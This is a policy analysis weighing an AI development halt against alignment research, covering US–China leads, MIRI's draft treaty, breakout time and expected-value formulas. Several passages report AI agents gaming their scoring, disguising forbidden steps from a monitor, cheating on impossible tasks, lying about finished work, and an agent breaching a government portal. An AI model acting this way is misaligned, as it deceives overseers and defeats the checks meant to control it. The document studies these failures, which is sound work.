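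Suppose one country leads by *L* months and halts, while its rival goes on making *s* months' worth of progress every month. The lead then lasts *L* ÷ *s* months:

| Lead when the halt begins | Rival at half its usual pace | Rival at its usual pace | Rival at twice its usual pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |

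If a country led its rival by six months and the rival kept its usual pace, a 90-day halt would cut the lead by about half. A year's halt would leave the country six months behind. A government that wanted to stay at least two months ahead could halt for up to four months.

The slower pace is plausible at first, because Chinese developers would have no new American models to imitate and would have to work out more of the methods themselves. The faster pace becomes more likely if AI systems take over much of AI research. The halting country might make up some of the lost time afterwards by using chips and ideas that had accumulated during the halt. If it made up half, a six-month halt would ultimately shorten its lead by three months.

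A country that fell six months behind in AI would be roughly where China has been for several years, and China has remained a great power. This suggests that losing the lead would not be a disaster. The argument is weaker if AI begins to improve itself, because a lead that matters little today could then grow quickly.

The size of the lead also limits what allies can do without China. The common safety standards that Dario Amodei proposed for democracies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) would make it harder for an American or European company to gain by cutting corners. The standards would not bind Chinese developers, so any slowdown among democracies alone would have to be shorter than their lead.

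Tighter control of chip exports could make such a slowdown last longer. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that it would require licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, exempting companies based in the United States. The department wanted to stop Chinese firms from using the chips through foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

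Such controls slow a rival rather than halting it, since China keeps the chips it has and makes more of its own. The leverage also shrinks as Chinese factories improve. China is already limiting its purchases of Nvidia's H200. Trump has suggested that Nvidia might sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the best, but China may not want them by then.

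### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at MIRI describe a joint halt in which the United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing council. Each could use its own intelligence services to check on the other, so neither would have to trust international inspectors completely.

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about four times the limit, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took about five times. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones at that scale.

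Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each sustains 400 trillion operations a second, a group of 16 would take almost five years to reach the upper limit but only 18 days to reach the lower one. The chip limit would therefore not prevent small unapproved runs.

Better algorithms would weaken these limits too. If efficiency tripled every year, after four years 16 chips could do in about 22 days what had taken them five years. The draft therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine the inspections. Scher and colleagues say research bans are normally a bad idea, and they would exempt safe, specialised work such as self-driving cars.

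Governments would look for chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and short-notice inspections. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the machines. To monitor research, officials would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the relevant skills and verify that approved training runs used only permitted methods.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They are replying to critics who say that finding old chips is unnecessary because new ones will soon outnumber them. This also limits what a chip register can achieve, because even the 10 per cent of computing power that an early register might miss could be more than enough for a secret project.

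If a country cheated, the others would begin with diplomatic pressure and sanctions. They could then disrupt its AI work by other means, which the draft does not specify. The agreement also aims to keep chips and chip-making equipment away from countries that refuse to join. If inspectors suspected a secret project but could not find it, governments might have to either risk letting it succeed or accept the risks of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

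Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would mean giving up America's technological lead, and that inspections could expose secrets. They think both are worth accepting because they expect the alternative to be far more dangerous. An optimist about alignment would disagree, because if alignment proves easy, the United States would have given up a real advantage to prevent a catastrophe that would not have happened anyway.

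The plan can begin with much smaller steps toward transparency and confidence-building, as arms control often has, and leave the strict limits until later. The United States would lose little of its lead in the first stages. The hardwired pause would likewise depend on agreement between Washington and Beijing.

### Breakout time

Breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control, is how long a country would need to reach a forbidden capability after deciding to break an agreement. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb, so that other governments would have time to notice and respond. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then expanded its enrichment. By 2024, American officials put Iran's breakout time at a week or two.

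The time a country would need to train a forbidden AI system depends heavily on how many chips it can use. Suppose the system takes 10²⁶ operations to train. A country that expelled the inspectors and seized 100,000 H100s in its own data centres could finish in 29 days. A hidden site with 10,000 of these chips would need about nine and a half months, and one with 1,000 would need almost eight years.

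An open breach is therefore fast but obvious, and a state that hides its breach to avoid notice has to train more slowly. Other governments have to detect the breach, agree on a response and make it work before the training finishes. Sanctions usually take longer than 29 days to have much effect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that letting countries keep their chips may leave too little time. They write that a defector might need a decade or more if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them.

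Progress in AI also shortens breakout time because a capable model can help its owner build the next one, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't speed up enriching the other half. The closer the permitted models are to the forbidden ones, the less warning anyone will get of a breakout. Some advocates of a pause would therefore aim for an estimated breakout time of two or three years, hoping that the true figure is at least one year. They would delete the most capable existing models if necessary to achieve this.

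A halt that leaves existing models and data centres alone is relatively easy to reverse if alignment proves easy. Dismantling factories and deleting models would lengthen breakout time and give much better protection against cheating, but it would take years to undo and would deprive people of tools they already use.

### Promises and threats

A leading state might try to reassure its rivals instead of halting. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could make this promise and still develop the technology. The promise would be worth making because a frightened rival might attack first. If so, racing ahead has strategic dangers that the argument about losing to China leaves out.

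A promise is hard to believe when breaking it would bring a large advantage. Governments usually try to solve this by making the promise publicly, so that breaking it would damage their reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough, because a country that could dominate all others might not care about its reputation, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Even if Beijing believed the current president, it might worry that the next one would have different intentions, or that overwhelming power would change either president's intentions.

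The United States can reassure its rivals more easily if they are unsure that AI can give one country decisive power, that the United States is about to get that power, or that it would use it against them. Modest steps may then be enough to prevent a war, because they only have to reduce a fear. These steps could include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern how American models behave, and changing the rules on who in government can use the most powerful systems.

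Patell and Guest note that the Chinese government may not distinguish between American companies and the American state. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the best human Go players, as evidence of American national power. A voluntary pause by one company would probably not reassure them, especially if they suspected that the American government was continuing AI development in secret.

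A state can rely on a rival's verified halt more than on its promise, because inspectors can check what a data centre is doing without having to predict what a future president will want. A domestic off-switch doesn't give this assurance, since its owner can turn the machines back on. Even with a verified halt, states will have to judge each other's intentions once it ends.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if one state tried to use AI to dominate the rest, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by hacking its training runs and, if that failed, attack its data centres. This threat should deter states from trying. The strategy is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

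Deterrence of this kind needs no treaty, and would let both countries keep developing AI at a similar pace. If alignment proved easy and nobody carried out the threat, deterrence would delay fewer benefits than a halt. But each side would have to judge from intelligence reports whether the other was going too far, and a mistake could start a war. Experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who think it most likely, and cite others who think it improbable.

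The threat of sabotage might also make a unilateral halt less damaging to the state that halts, since it would still have some way to stop a rival from getting too far ahead. But it would have to be willing to sabotage a country that was only continuing work the halting state had given up.

### What China has said, and what the talks have produced

Chinese analysts are sceptical of a pause for many of the same reasons as American ones. After Anthropic called in June 2026 for an option to slow down, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai wrote that no state was inclined to restrict its capabilities voluntarily. They argued that training can take place out of sight in private data centres, that new algorithms are hard to detect from outside, and that AI might advance by several generations while diplomats negotiated.

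The Fudan researchers were suspicious of Anthropic too. The company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public three days before it published its proposal, and it released two new models five days after publication. It also does sensitive work for American intelligence agencies. Like Sacks, the researchers suspect that the company's safety arguments serve its own interests, but they fear a different government. American critics of a pause often assume that China would exploit one, while the Fudan researchers are wary of the company's ties to the American security establishment.

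The two governments nevertheless held a first discussion of AI in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that week, he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced. Neither agreement limits which AI models anyone may train.

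An incident channel is useful even to people who oppose any halt, because in a crisis it could help convince the other side that an attack by an escaped AI agent was not deliberate. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for a warning would be an agent breaking into computers in the other country. Australia has already said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there. Each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Such rules would also form part of halting capacity, but they would not reduce either country's lead.

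Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account that belongs to China's state broadcaster, listed topics the talks might cover in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published before the November round. It suggested that the two sides agree on what counts as a serious risk, and decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if someone fails to report one. It also wanted more countries to have a say. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. That is close to what Trump rejected in Shenzhen.

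Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). An opinion article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposed that they also discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Shared testing standards could later make it easier to agree on what would justify a halt or when one should end.

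When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said afterwards (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff (*Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how it would check that the other was keeping to the agreement, according to TechRadar.

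The United States and China confirmed 27 November for their next round of AI talks, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi also expected to meet again in Miami in December, although their dispute over chips remained unresolved. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. If he is right, a joint halt is a long way off, and an American government that ordered a halt soon would probably have to halt alone.

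### Why easy alignment raises the stakes

A state that halts alone loses the most ground to its rivals if alignment is easy, which is also when the halt was unnecessary. A rival that carries on then gets a powerful system that does what it wants. Even Scher and colleagues accept that an aligned superintelligence might give whoever controlled it unrivalled economic and military power. If alignment is hard, the rival may instead build a system it cannot control, which would be terrible for everyone, including the rival.

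It is uncertain how much greater the loss would be. Patell and Guest point out that a country could not safely dominate a nuclear power unless it could prevent devastating retaliation, which would be technically very demanding. A rival that took the lead might therefore gain larger export earnings and better weapons without gaining control of the world.

Easy alignment also makes a joint halt harder to maintain. In a hard world, fear of losing control discourages cheating even if nobody is watching. Suppose a government would gain *G* by secretly building a system that worked, and lose *D* if the system escaped control. If *p* is its estimate of the chance that alignment is hard, and nobody would catch it, cheating looks worthwhile when:

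(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *D*

The more optimistic a government is about alignment, the worse a disaster has to be to put it off:

| Government's estimate that alignment is hard | How many times larger than the gain the loss must be to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1 |

When fear of disaster no longer deters governments from cheating on a halt, inspection has to. A government that puts the chance that alignment is hard at 5 per cent, values success at 100 and counts a disaster as a loss of 1,000 would gain 45 on average by cheating. If inspectors have an even chance of catching and stopping the project in time, the penalty for being caught must exceed 45 to deter it. If they catch nine projects out of ten, a penalty of just over 5 is enough.

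The same government would have no reason to cheat if it thought there was a 10 per cent chance that alignment was hard, because the expected loss would then outweigh the expected gain. A small difference in optimism can therefore determine whether a country keeps to an agreement. As evidence accumulated that alignment was easy, both sides would become more tempted to cheat and more worried that the other was about to. Governments could reduce that danger by agreeing in advance on what evidence would end the halt, and ending it for everyone on the same day.

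## Is alignment research the better hedge?

An optimist who wants some protection in case alignment proves hard could fund alignment research instead of the capacity to halt AI development. Research is attractive because it cannot be used to shut down anybody's computers, and because better-behaved AI is useful even if alignment proves easy. But if alignment is hard, which is when the hedge is needed, research may not succeed in time.

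### From optimistic to pessimistic scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) groups scenarios by how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic scenarios, the methods developers had in 2023 are largely sufficient. The best known of these is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. In the intermediate scenarios, a catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

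Alignment research does some good even if alignment proves easy. Anthropic expects its alignment work to bring useful applications sooner and to reduce some of the everyday harms of AI. The capacity to halt development could help only with other dangers, such as terrorism, because misalignment wouldn't require a halt.

The intermediate scenarios can turn out to be easy or hard worlds, because success depends on how much effort people make and how long they have. More research adds to the effort, while a halt gives people more time. Research has a practical advantage, since it can help even if nobody has noticed the danger, whereas a halt helps only if officials recognise the danger and act on it.

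Anthropic also mentions a "near-pessimistic" scenario, in which the right response might be to concentrate on safety research while "halting AI progress in the meantime". The capacity to halt is most valuable in this scenario, because safety research would come too late without a halt. The research would still be necessary, since a halt alone would only postpone the problem.

If alignment is impossible, only a permanent limit on AI would avoid the catastrophe. Research could still produce the evidence that a limit was necessary. Anthropic says its role in this case would be to show that safety techniques do not work and to sound the alarm. That warning would achieve little unless governments could then stop development.

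Anthropic calls its spread of projects a portfolio, though nearly everything in it is research. That is natural for a company that employs researchers and cannot set up an international halt by itself. Anthropic also warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, so an optimist can't wait to find out which scenario is real before choosing a hedge.

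### What automated researchers can do

Alignment research would be a better hedge if it were faster. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the question of whether alignment can keep up now that AI models help develop their successors. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the project's AI agents outperformed human researchers when working on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

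In a larger, later study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. These included deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which here meant giving way to a user's mistaken belief.

For each failure, four agents first reviewed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their results. They were not allowed to copy a stronger model's answers or use test data, and another AI system read their code to enforce this.

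Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model's performance and perfect performance it closed. They combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean. With two tests, for example, a method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on one and 20 per cent on the other would score 40 per cent. A method had to improve the model on every test to score above zero. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

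The agents reduced all ten failures. For each one, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly remained effective when another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best automated method did better on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours' work. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers 20 per cent. But the comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts,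 so it was probably due in part to luck.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 one researcher would earn for an eight-hour proposal.

Another of their experiments was closer to what a developer would need. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Training on about 2,400 examples raised the early version's score to 65 per cent on an audit of the ten failures. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit measured only those ten failures.

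These results suggest that once people can measure a fault, correcting it may be quick and inexpensive. This is good news for intermediate scenarios but less relevant to a hard world, where the most dangerous fault may be one nobody can measure. The study depended on people having already built several good tests for each failure. When agents had only one test, their methods did not generalise to other tests.

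Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers use to make models better at long tasks. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempt to correct them would take far longer than 30 minutes. The researchers worry that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure.

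A monitor that read the agents' work and reasoning afterwards caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but some had imitated a test's format or disguised a forbidden step so that the reviewer would miss it. None of the methods that the study reported as its best came from cheating. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that agents more determined to cheat might tamper with the scoring.

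### What research costs

Alignment research is expensive, because good tests take human effort to design and work on the largest models uses a lot of computing power. Its more serious drawbacks are probably that it can speed up AI development and lead people to believe that a dangerous system is safe.

Many alignment methods also make AI more useful and profitable, which speeds up its development. For this reason, researchers still argue about whether RLHF was safety research, though Anthropic maintains that it was. If alignment is easy, the extra speed is a benefit because medicines and other products arrive sooner, but if alignment is hard, it leaves less time to find a solution.

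Anthropic's approach also requires it to stay near the frontier. It argues that the most serious problems may arise only in systems with nearly human abilities, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It acknowledges that safety research could accelerate dangerous technology. Companies would do some of this research without public funding, because they want models that do what customers ask. A government would get more for its money by funding work with less commercial value, such as looking for evidence that a profitable model is unsafe.

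False assurance could be a much larger cost. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated research could lead developers to trust a dangerous system even if none of the research agents was scheming. (All four work at Britain's AI Security Institute.)

The argument starts from developers' need for a reliable estimate of the probability that their next system is secretly pursuing its own goals. They cannot test this directly by giving the system an opportunity to do serious harm, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and readings of the model's internal activity, and judge how much the results reveal. People are often systematically wrong in such judgements. If agents learn from human approval, their remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people fail to notice.

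In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, but physicists abandoned the idea after further experiments and the theory of relativity. An alignment researcher may not be able to correct a mistake this way, because the experiment that exposes it could be the release of a dangerous system.

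Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how developers combine evidence. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned, and three tests each miss 20 per cent of misaligned systems but never fail an aligned one. If the tests are independent, passing all three reduces the chance of misalignment to about 0.1 per cent. If all three miss the same systems, the chance is still about 2.2 per cent. Agents with the same training are likely to share blind spots, so a thousand automated studies could provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones.

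Models already make unreliable claims about their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible programming tasks. In other tests they cite, GPT-5.5 lied about having finished the task 29 per cent of the time. People can catch many such errors today, but catching them will become harder as agents take on research that is difficult to check. Chen and colleagues avoided much of the problem by choosing failures with established tests.

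Safety checks have already falsely reassured at least one developer. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had not warned it of misalignment as severe as the incidents showed. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. It also found that the biased reasoning behind the incidents had become less common in its newer models, which it thinks is due to improved training. Alignment research therefore failed to detect the fault at first, but later probably helped to reduce it.

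### The break-even probability

A simple calculation shows where optimists and supporters of halting capacity disagree. Let *p* be the probability that alignment is hard, *L* the loss in that case if nobody can order a halt, and *q* the chance that a halt comes in time and averts the loss. Halting capacity then prevents an expected loss of *pqL*.

People bear the standing cost, *S*, in every world, and it includes the expected cost of abuse. They bear the cost of a needless halt, *D*, only if alignment is easy and officials order a halt anyway. The chance that alignment is easy is 1 − *p*, and *f* is the chance of a needless halt in that case. Halting capacity is worth having if:

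*pqL* > *S* + (1 − *p*)*fD*

Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives *p*(*qL* + *fD*) > *S* + *fD*. The break-even probability is therefore:

(*S* + *fD*) ÷ (*qL* + *fD*)

A halt would also delay some benefits if alignment is hard, but the formula omits that delay because the loss a halt could avert in that case is so much larger.

The two cases in the next table are illustrations, with invented values:

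| | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in a hard world (*L*) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a halt averts it (*q*) | 30% | 5% |
| Standing cost (*S*) | 5 | 20 |
| Chance of a needless halt if alignment is easy (*f*) | 20% | 50% |
| Cost of a needless halt (*D*) | 50 | 200 |
| Break-even probability | 5% | 80% |

In the favourable case, the expected loss from a needless halt in an easy world is 20 per cent of 50, or 10. The break-even probability of a hard world is 15 ÷ 310, or about 5 per cent. Many optimists think a hard world is at least that likely, so they should want the capacity to halt. In the unfavourable case, the break-even probability is 120 ÷ 150, or 80 per cent, so even someone who thinks alignment is probably hard should reject the capacity if they put the probability below 80 per cent.

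Even a small chance of severe abuse can change whether the capacity to halt is worth having. Suppose it brings a 2 per cent chance of lasting tyranny, and that such tyranny would be as bad as the loss in a hard world. The standing cost in the favourable case then rises from 5 to 25, and the break-even probability rises to about 11 per cent. Someone who puts the chance of a hard world at 10 per cent would now reject the capacity instead of accepting it.

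If the loss in a hard world is the death of everyone alive, one unit is about 8.2 million lives, and a 50-unit loss from a needless halt would equal 410 million deaths. The highest toll worked out above for a one-year halt was 60 million deaths, or about 7 units, and that assumed AI could almost abolish ageing. A 50-unit loss makes more sense as a 5 per cent chance that the halt never ends, if losing advanced AI for ever would be as bad as extinction.

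A short halt adds little to the total cost if AI's benefits are more modest. If AI would eventually prevent 1 per cent of deaths, a year's delay would result in about 620,000 deaths that AI would have prevented, or 0.08 units. Using that figure in the favourable case lowers the break-even probability to 1.7 per cent, almost all of which is due to the standing cost.

A standing cost of 5 has to consist mostly of abuse, burdens on developers and other indirect harms, because direct spending is too small to account for much of it. Even if the catastrophe destroyed only one year of world output, about $110 trillion, each unit would be worth $110 billion. A chip register that cost $100 million a year would take more than a thousand years to add up to one unit.

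### Which hedge is worth more

If additional research reduces the loss in a hard world by a fraction *r* and costs *R*, it is worth *prL* − *R*. Suppose it reduces the loss by 10 per cent and costs one unit. At a 10 per cent chance of a hard world, research is then worth 9. Halting capacity is worth 16 in the favourable case and −105 in the unfavourable one. The next table gives the same comparison for other probabilities:

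| Chance of a hard world | Research | Capacity, favourable case | Favourable case with 2% chance of tyranny | Capacity, unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | −11.9 | −31.9 | −118.5 |
| 5% | 4 | 0.5 | −19.5 | −112.5 |
| 10% | 9 | 16 | −4 | −105 |
| 30% | 29 | 78 | 58 | −75 |
| 50% | 49 | 140 | 120 | −45 |

Alignment research is the safer choice for someone who strongly expects alignment to be easy. It costs little if they are right, so it breaks even at a 1 per cent chance that alignment is hard. In the favourable case, the capacity to halt becomes the better choice when that chance reaches about 7 per cent, because it averts 30 per cent of the loss on average, compared with 10 per cent for research. In the unfavourable case, research is better at every probability in the table.

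The assumed value of research is uncertain too. If research made dangerous systems arrive sooner and this cancelled three of the ten percentage points, research would be worth 6 instead of 9 at a 10 per cent chance of a hard world. If false assurance made the expected loss 5 per cent larger overall, research would be worth −6. The formula also leaves out the harm dictators could do with well-aligned AI if research succeeds.

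At a 10 per cent chance of a hard world, fairly small changes can reverse the ranking of the two hedges. Starting from the favourable case and changing one value at a time, research becomes the better hedge if:

- the chance that a halt averts the loss is below 23 per cent;
- the chance of a needless halt in an easy world is above 36 per cent; or
- the chance of lasting tyranny is above 0.7 per cent.

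Nobody can estimate any of these precisely enough to be confident about the ranking. The evidence on false alarms and abuse comes from a few incidents and from other technologies, and no government has ordered a halt of this kind.

The chance that a halt averts the loss is perhaps the hardest to estimate, because it requires an alarm to sound, governments to act in time and make the halt hold, and researchers to solve the problem before the halt ends. If the chances of these are 80, 75 and 50 per cent, the overall chance is 30 per cent, as in the favourable case. If they are 50, 40 and 25 per cent, it is 5 per cent.

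This chance also depends on how readily officials order a halt. Suppose each warning sounds in 80 per cent of hard worlds and 20 per cent of easy ones. Waiting for two independent warnings instead of one lowers the chance of averting the loss from 30 to 24 per cent and the chance of a needless halt from 20 to 4 per cent. If the chance of a hard world is 10 per cent, the capacity's value rises from 16 to 17.2. Real warnings are rarely independent, so the improvement would probably be smaller or disappear.

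Ordering a halt immediately would remove the need for an alarm, raising the chance of averting the loss to 37.5 per cent, but in an easy world the halt would certainly be needless. At a 10 per cent chance of a hard world, the result of an immediate halt is −12.5, compared with 16 for keeping the capacity in reserve. Redwood Research makes a similar point about an imaginary AI developer, whose uncertainty about how hard safety is makes plans to "shut it all down now" less appealing, because they are most promising if safety is very difficult. This is a better argument against an immediate halt than against preparing for one.

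### How the hedges help each other

Research and halting capacity are only partly alternatives, because a halt depends on research to succeed. If little research took place during a halt, the chance of solving alignment before the halt ended might be 10 per cent instead of 50, and the overall chance of averting the loss would fall from 30 to 6 per cent. With the chance of a hard world still at 10 per cent, halting capacity would then be worth −8 in the favourable case.

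Even supporters of a halt rely on research in this way. Barnett and Scher would keep their moratorium until researchers had "justified confidence" that progress could resume without catastrophe. They largely leave open how development should then proceed, but mention a single international project as one possibility.

More time could be very valuable to researchers. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates a 7 per cent chance of an AI takeover under a plan in which countries cooperate and developers have about ten years to spare, and a 75 per cent chance if almost nobody makes an effort. These are personal estimates, and the difference reflects more work and better cooperation as well as more time. Greenblatt still recommends concentrating on less ambitious plans that depend on staff and leaders within AI companies.

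*AI 2040*, a July 2026 plan from the AI Futures Project, uses a halt mainly to give researchers time. In the plan, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, explains in Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems. The two governments register and inspect AI chips, then let capabilities rise under a shared limit. In the mid-2030s they pause capabilities at roughly the level of the most brilliant people. Vast numbers of these AI systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while other AI systems and people watch them.

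Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives several reasons why the pause cannot last for ever. Most apply to any long halt: agreements between rivals tend to collapse, training gets cheaper, and the world stays exposed to other dangers that advanced AI might reduce. Hidden chips also limit how long the pause can last. The AI Futures Project expects governments to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and thinks a secret project with the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

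*AI 2040* is a recommendation, not a prediction, and it assumes that the American government makes only good decisions. The plan also depends on automated researchers that nobody has yet proved to be aligned. Its safeguards aim to keep them from escaping or causing harm, but they do not ensure that the research is correct. Bowkis and colleagues' argument applies here too, since the automated researchers could honestly reach a wrong conclusion and the governments could end the pause because of it. But a long pause would at least give people time to check the work.

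Optimists object that a halt would slow alignment research by confining it to existing models. Whether it would depends on how governments design the halt. A 30-minute training run on one H200 takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, if the chip sustains 400 trillion a second. MIRI's draft agreement would leave runs below 10²² operations unmonitored, so experiments like those in the August study could continue at more than ten thousand times that size. Researchers could also use models far more capable than those available when optimists first raised the objection in 2023. But some problems may appear only in more powerful systems, and a broad ban on AI research could stop useful alignment work.

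Research can also make a needless halt less likely. In the favourable case, with a 10 per cent chance that alignment is hard, research alone is worth 9 and halting capacity alone is worth 16. Together they are worth 22 rather than 25, because research has already removed some of the loss that a halt might avert. But if research also produced better tests that halved the chance of a needless halt, the combination would be worth 26.5.

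Bad research could have the opposite effect. Suppose overconfident safety assessments halved the chance that an alarm would sound, in both easy and hard worlds. The value of the capacity to halt would then fall from 16 to 5.5, a loss of 10.5, which is more than the 9 that research was supposed to add. Someone who wants both hedges should therefore spend some of the research money on independent tests by different teams using different methods.

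Good evidence could also show when to stop paying for the capacity. If research lowered the chance of a hard world from 10 to 3 per cent, the capacity would be worth −5.7 in the favourable case. A government that accepted this evidence should dismantle most of what it had built, keeping any parts that were useful for other reasons, such as a register that helped catch chip smugglers.
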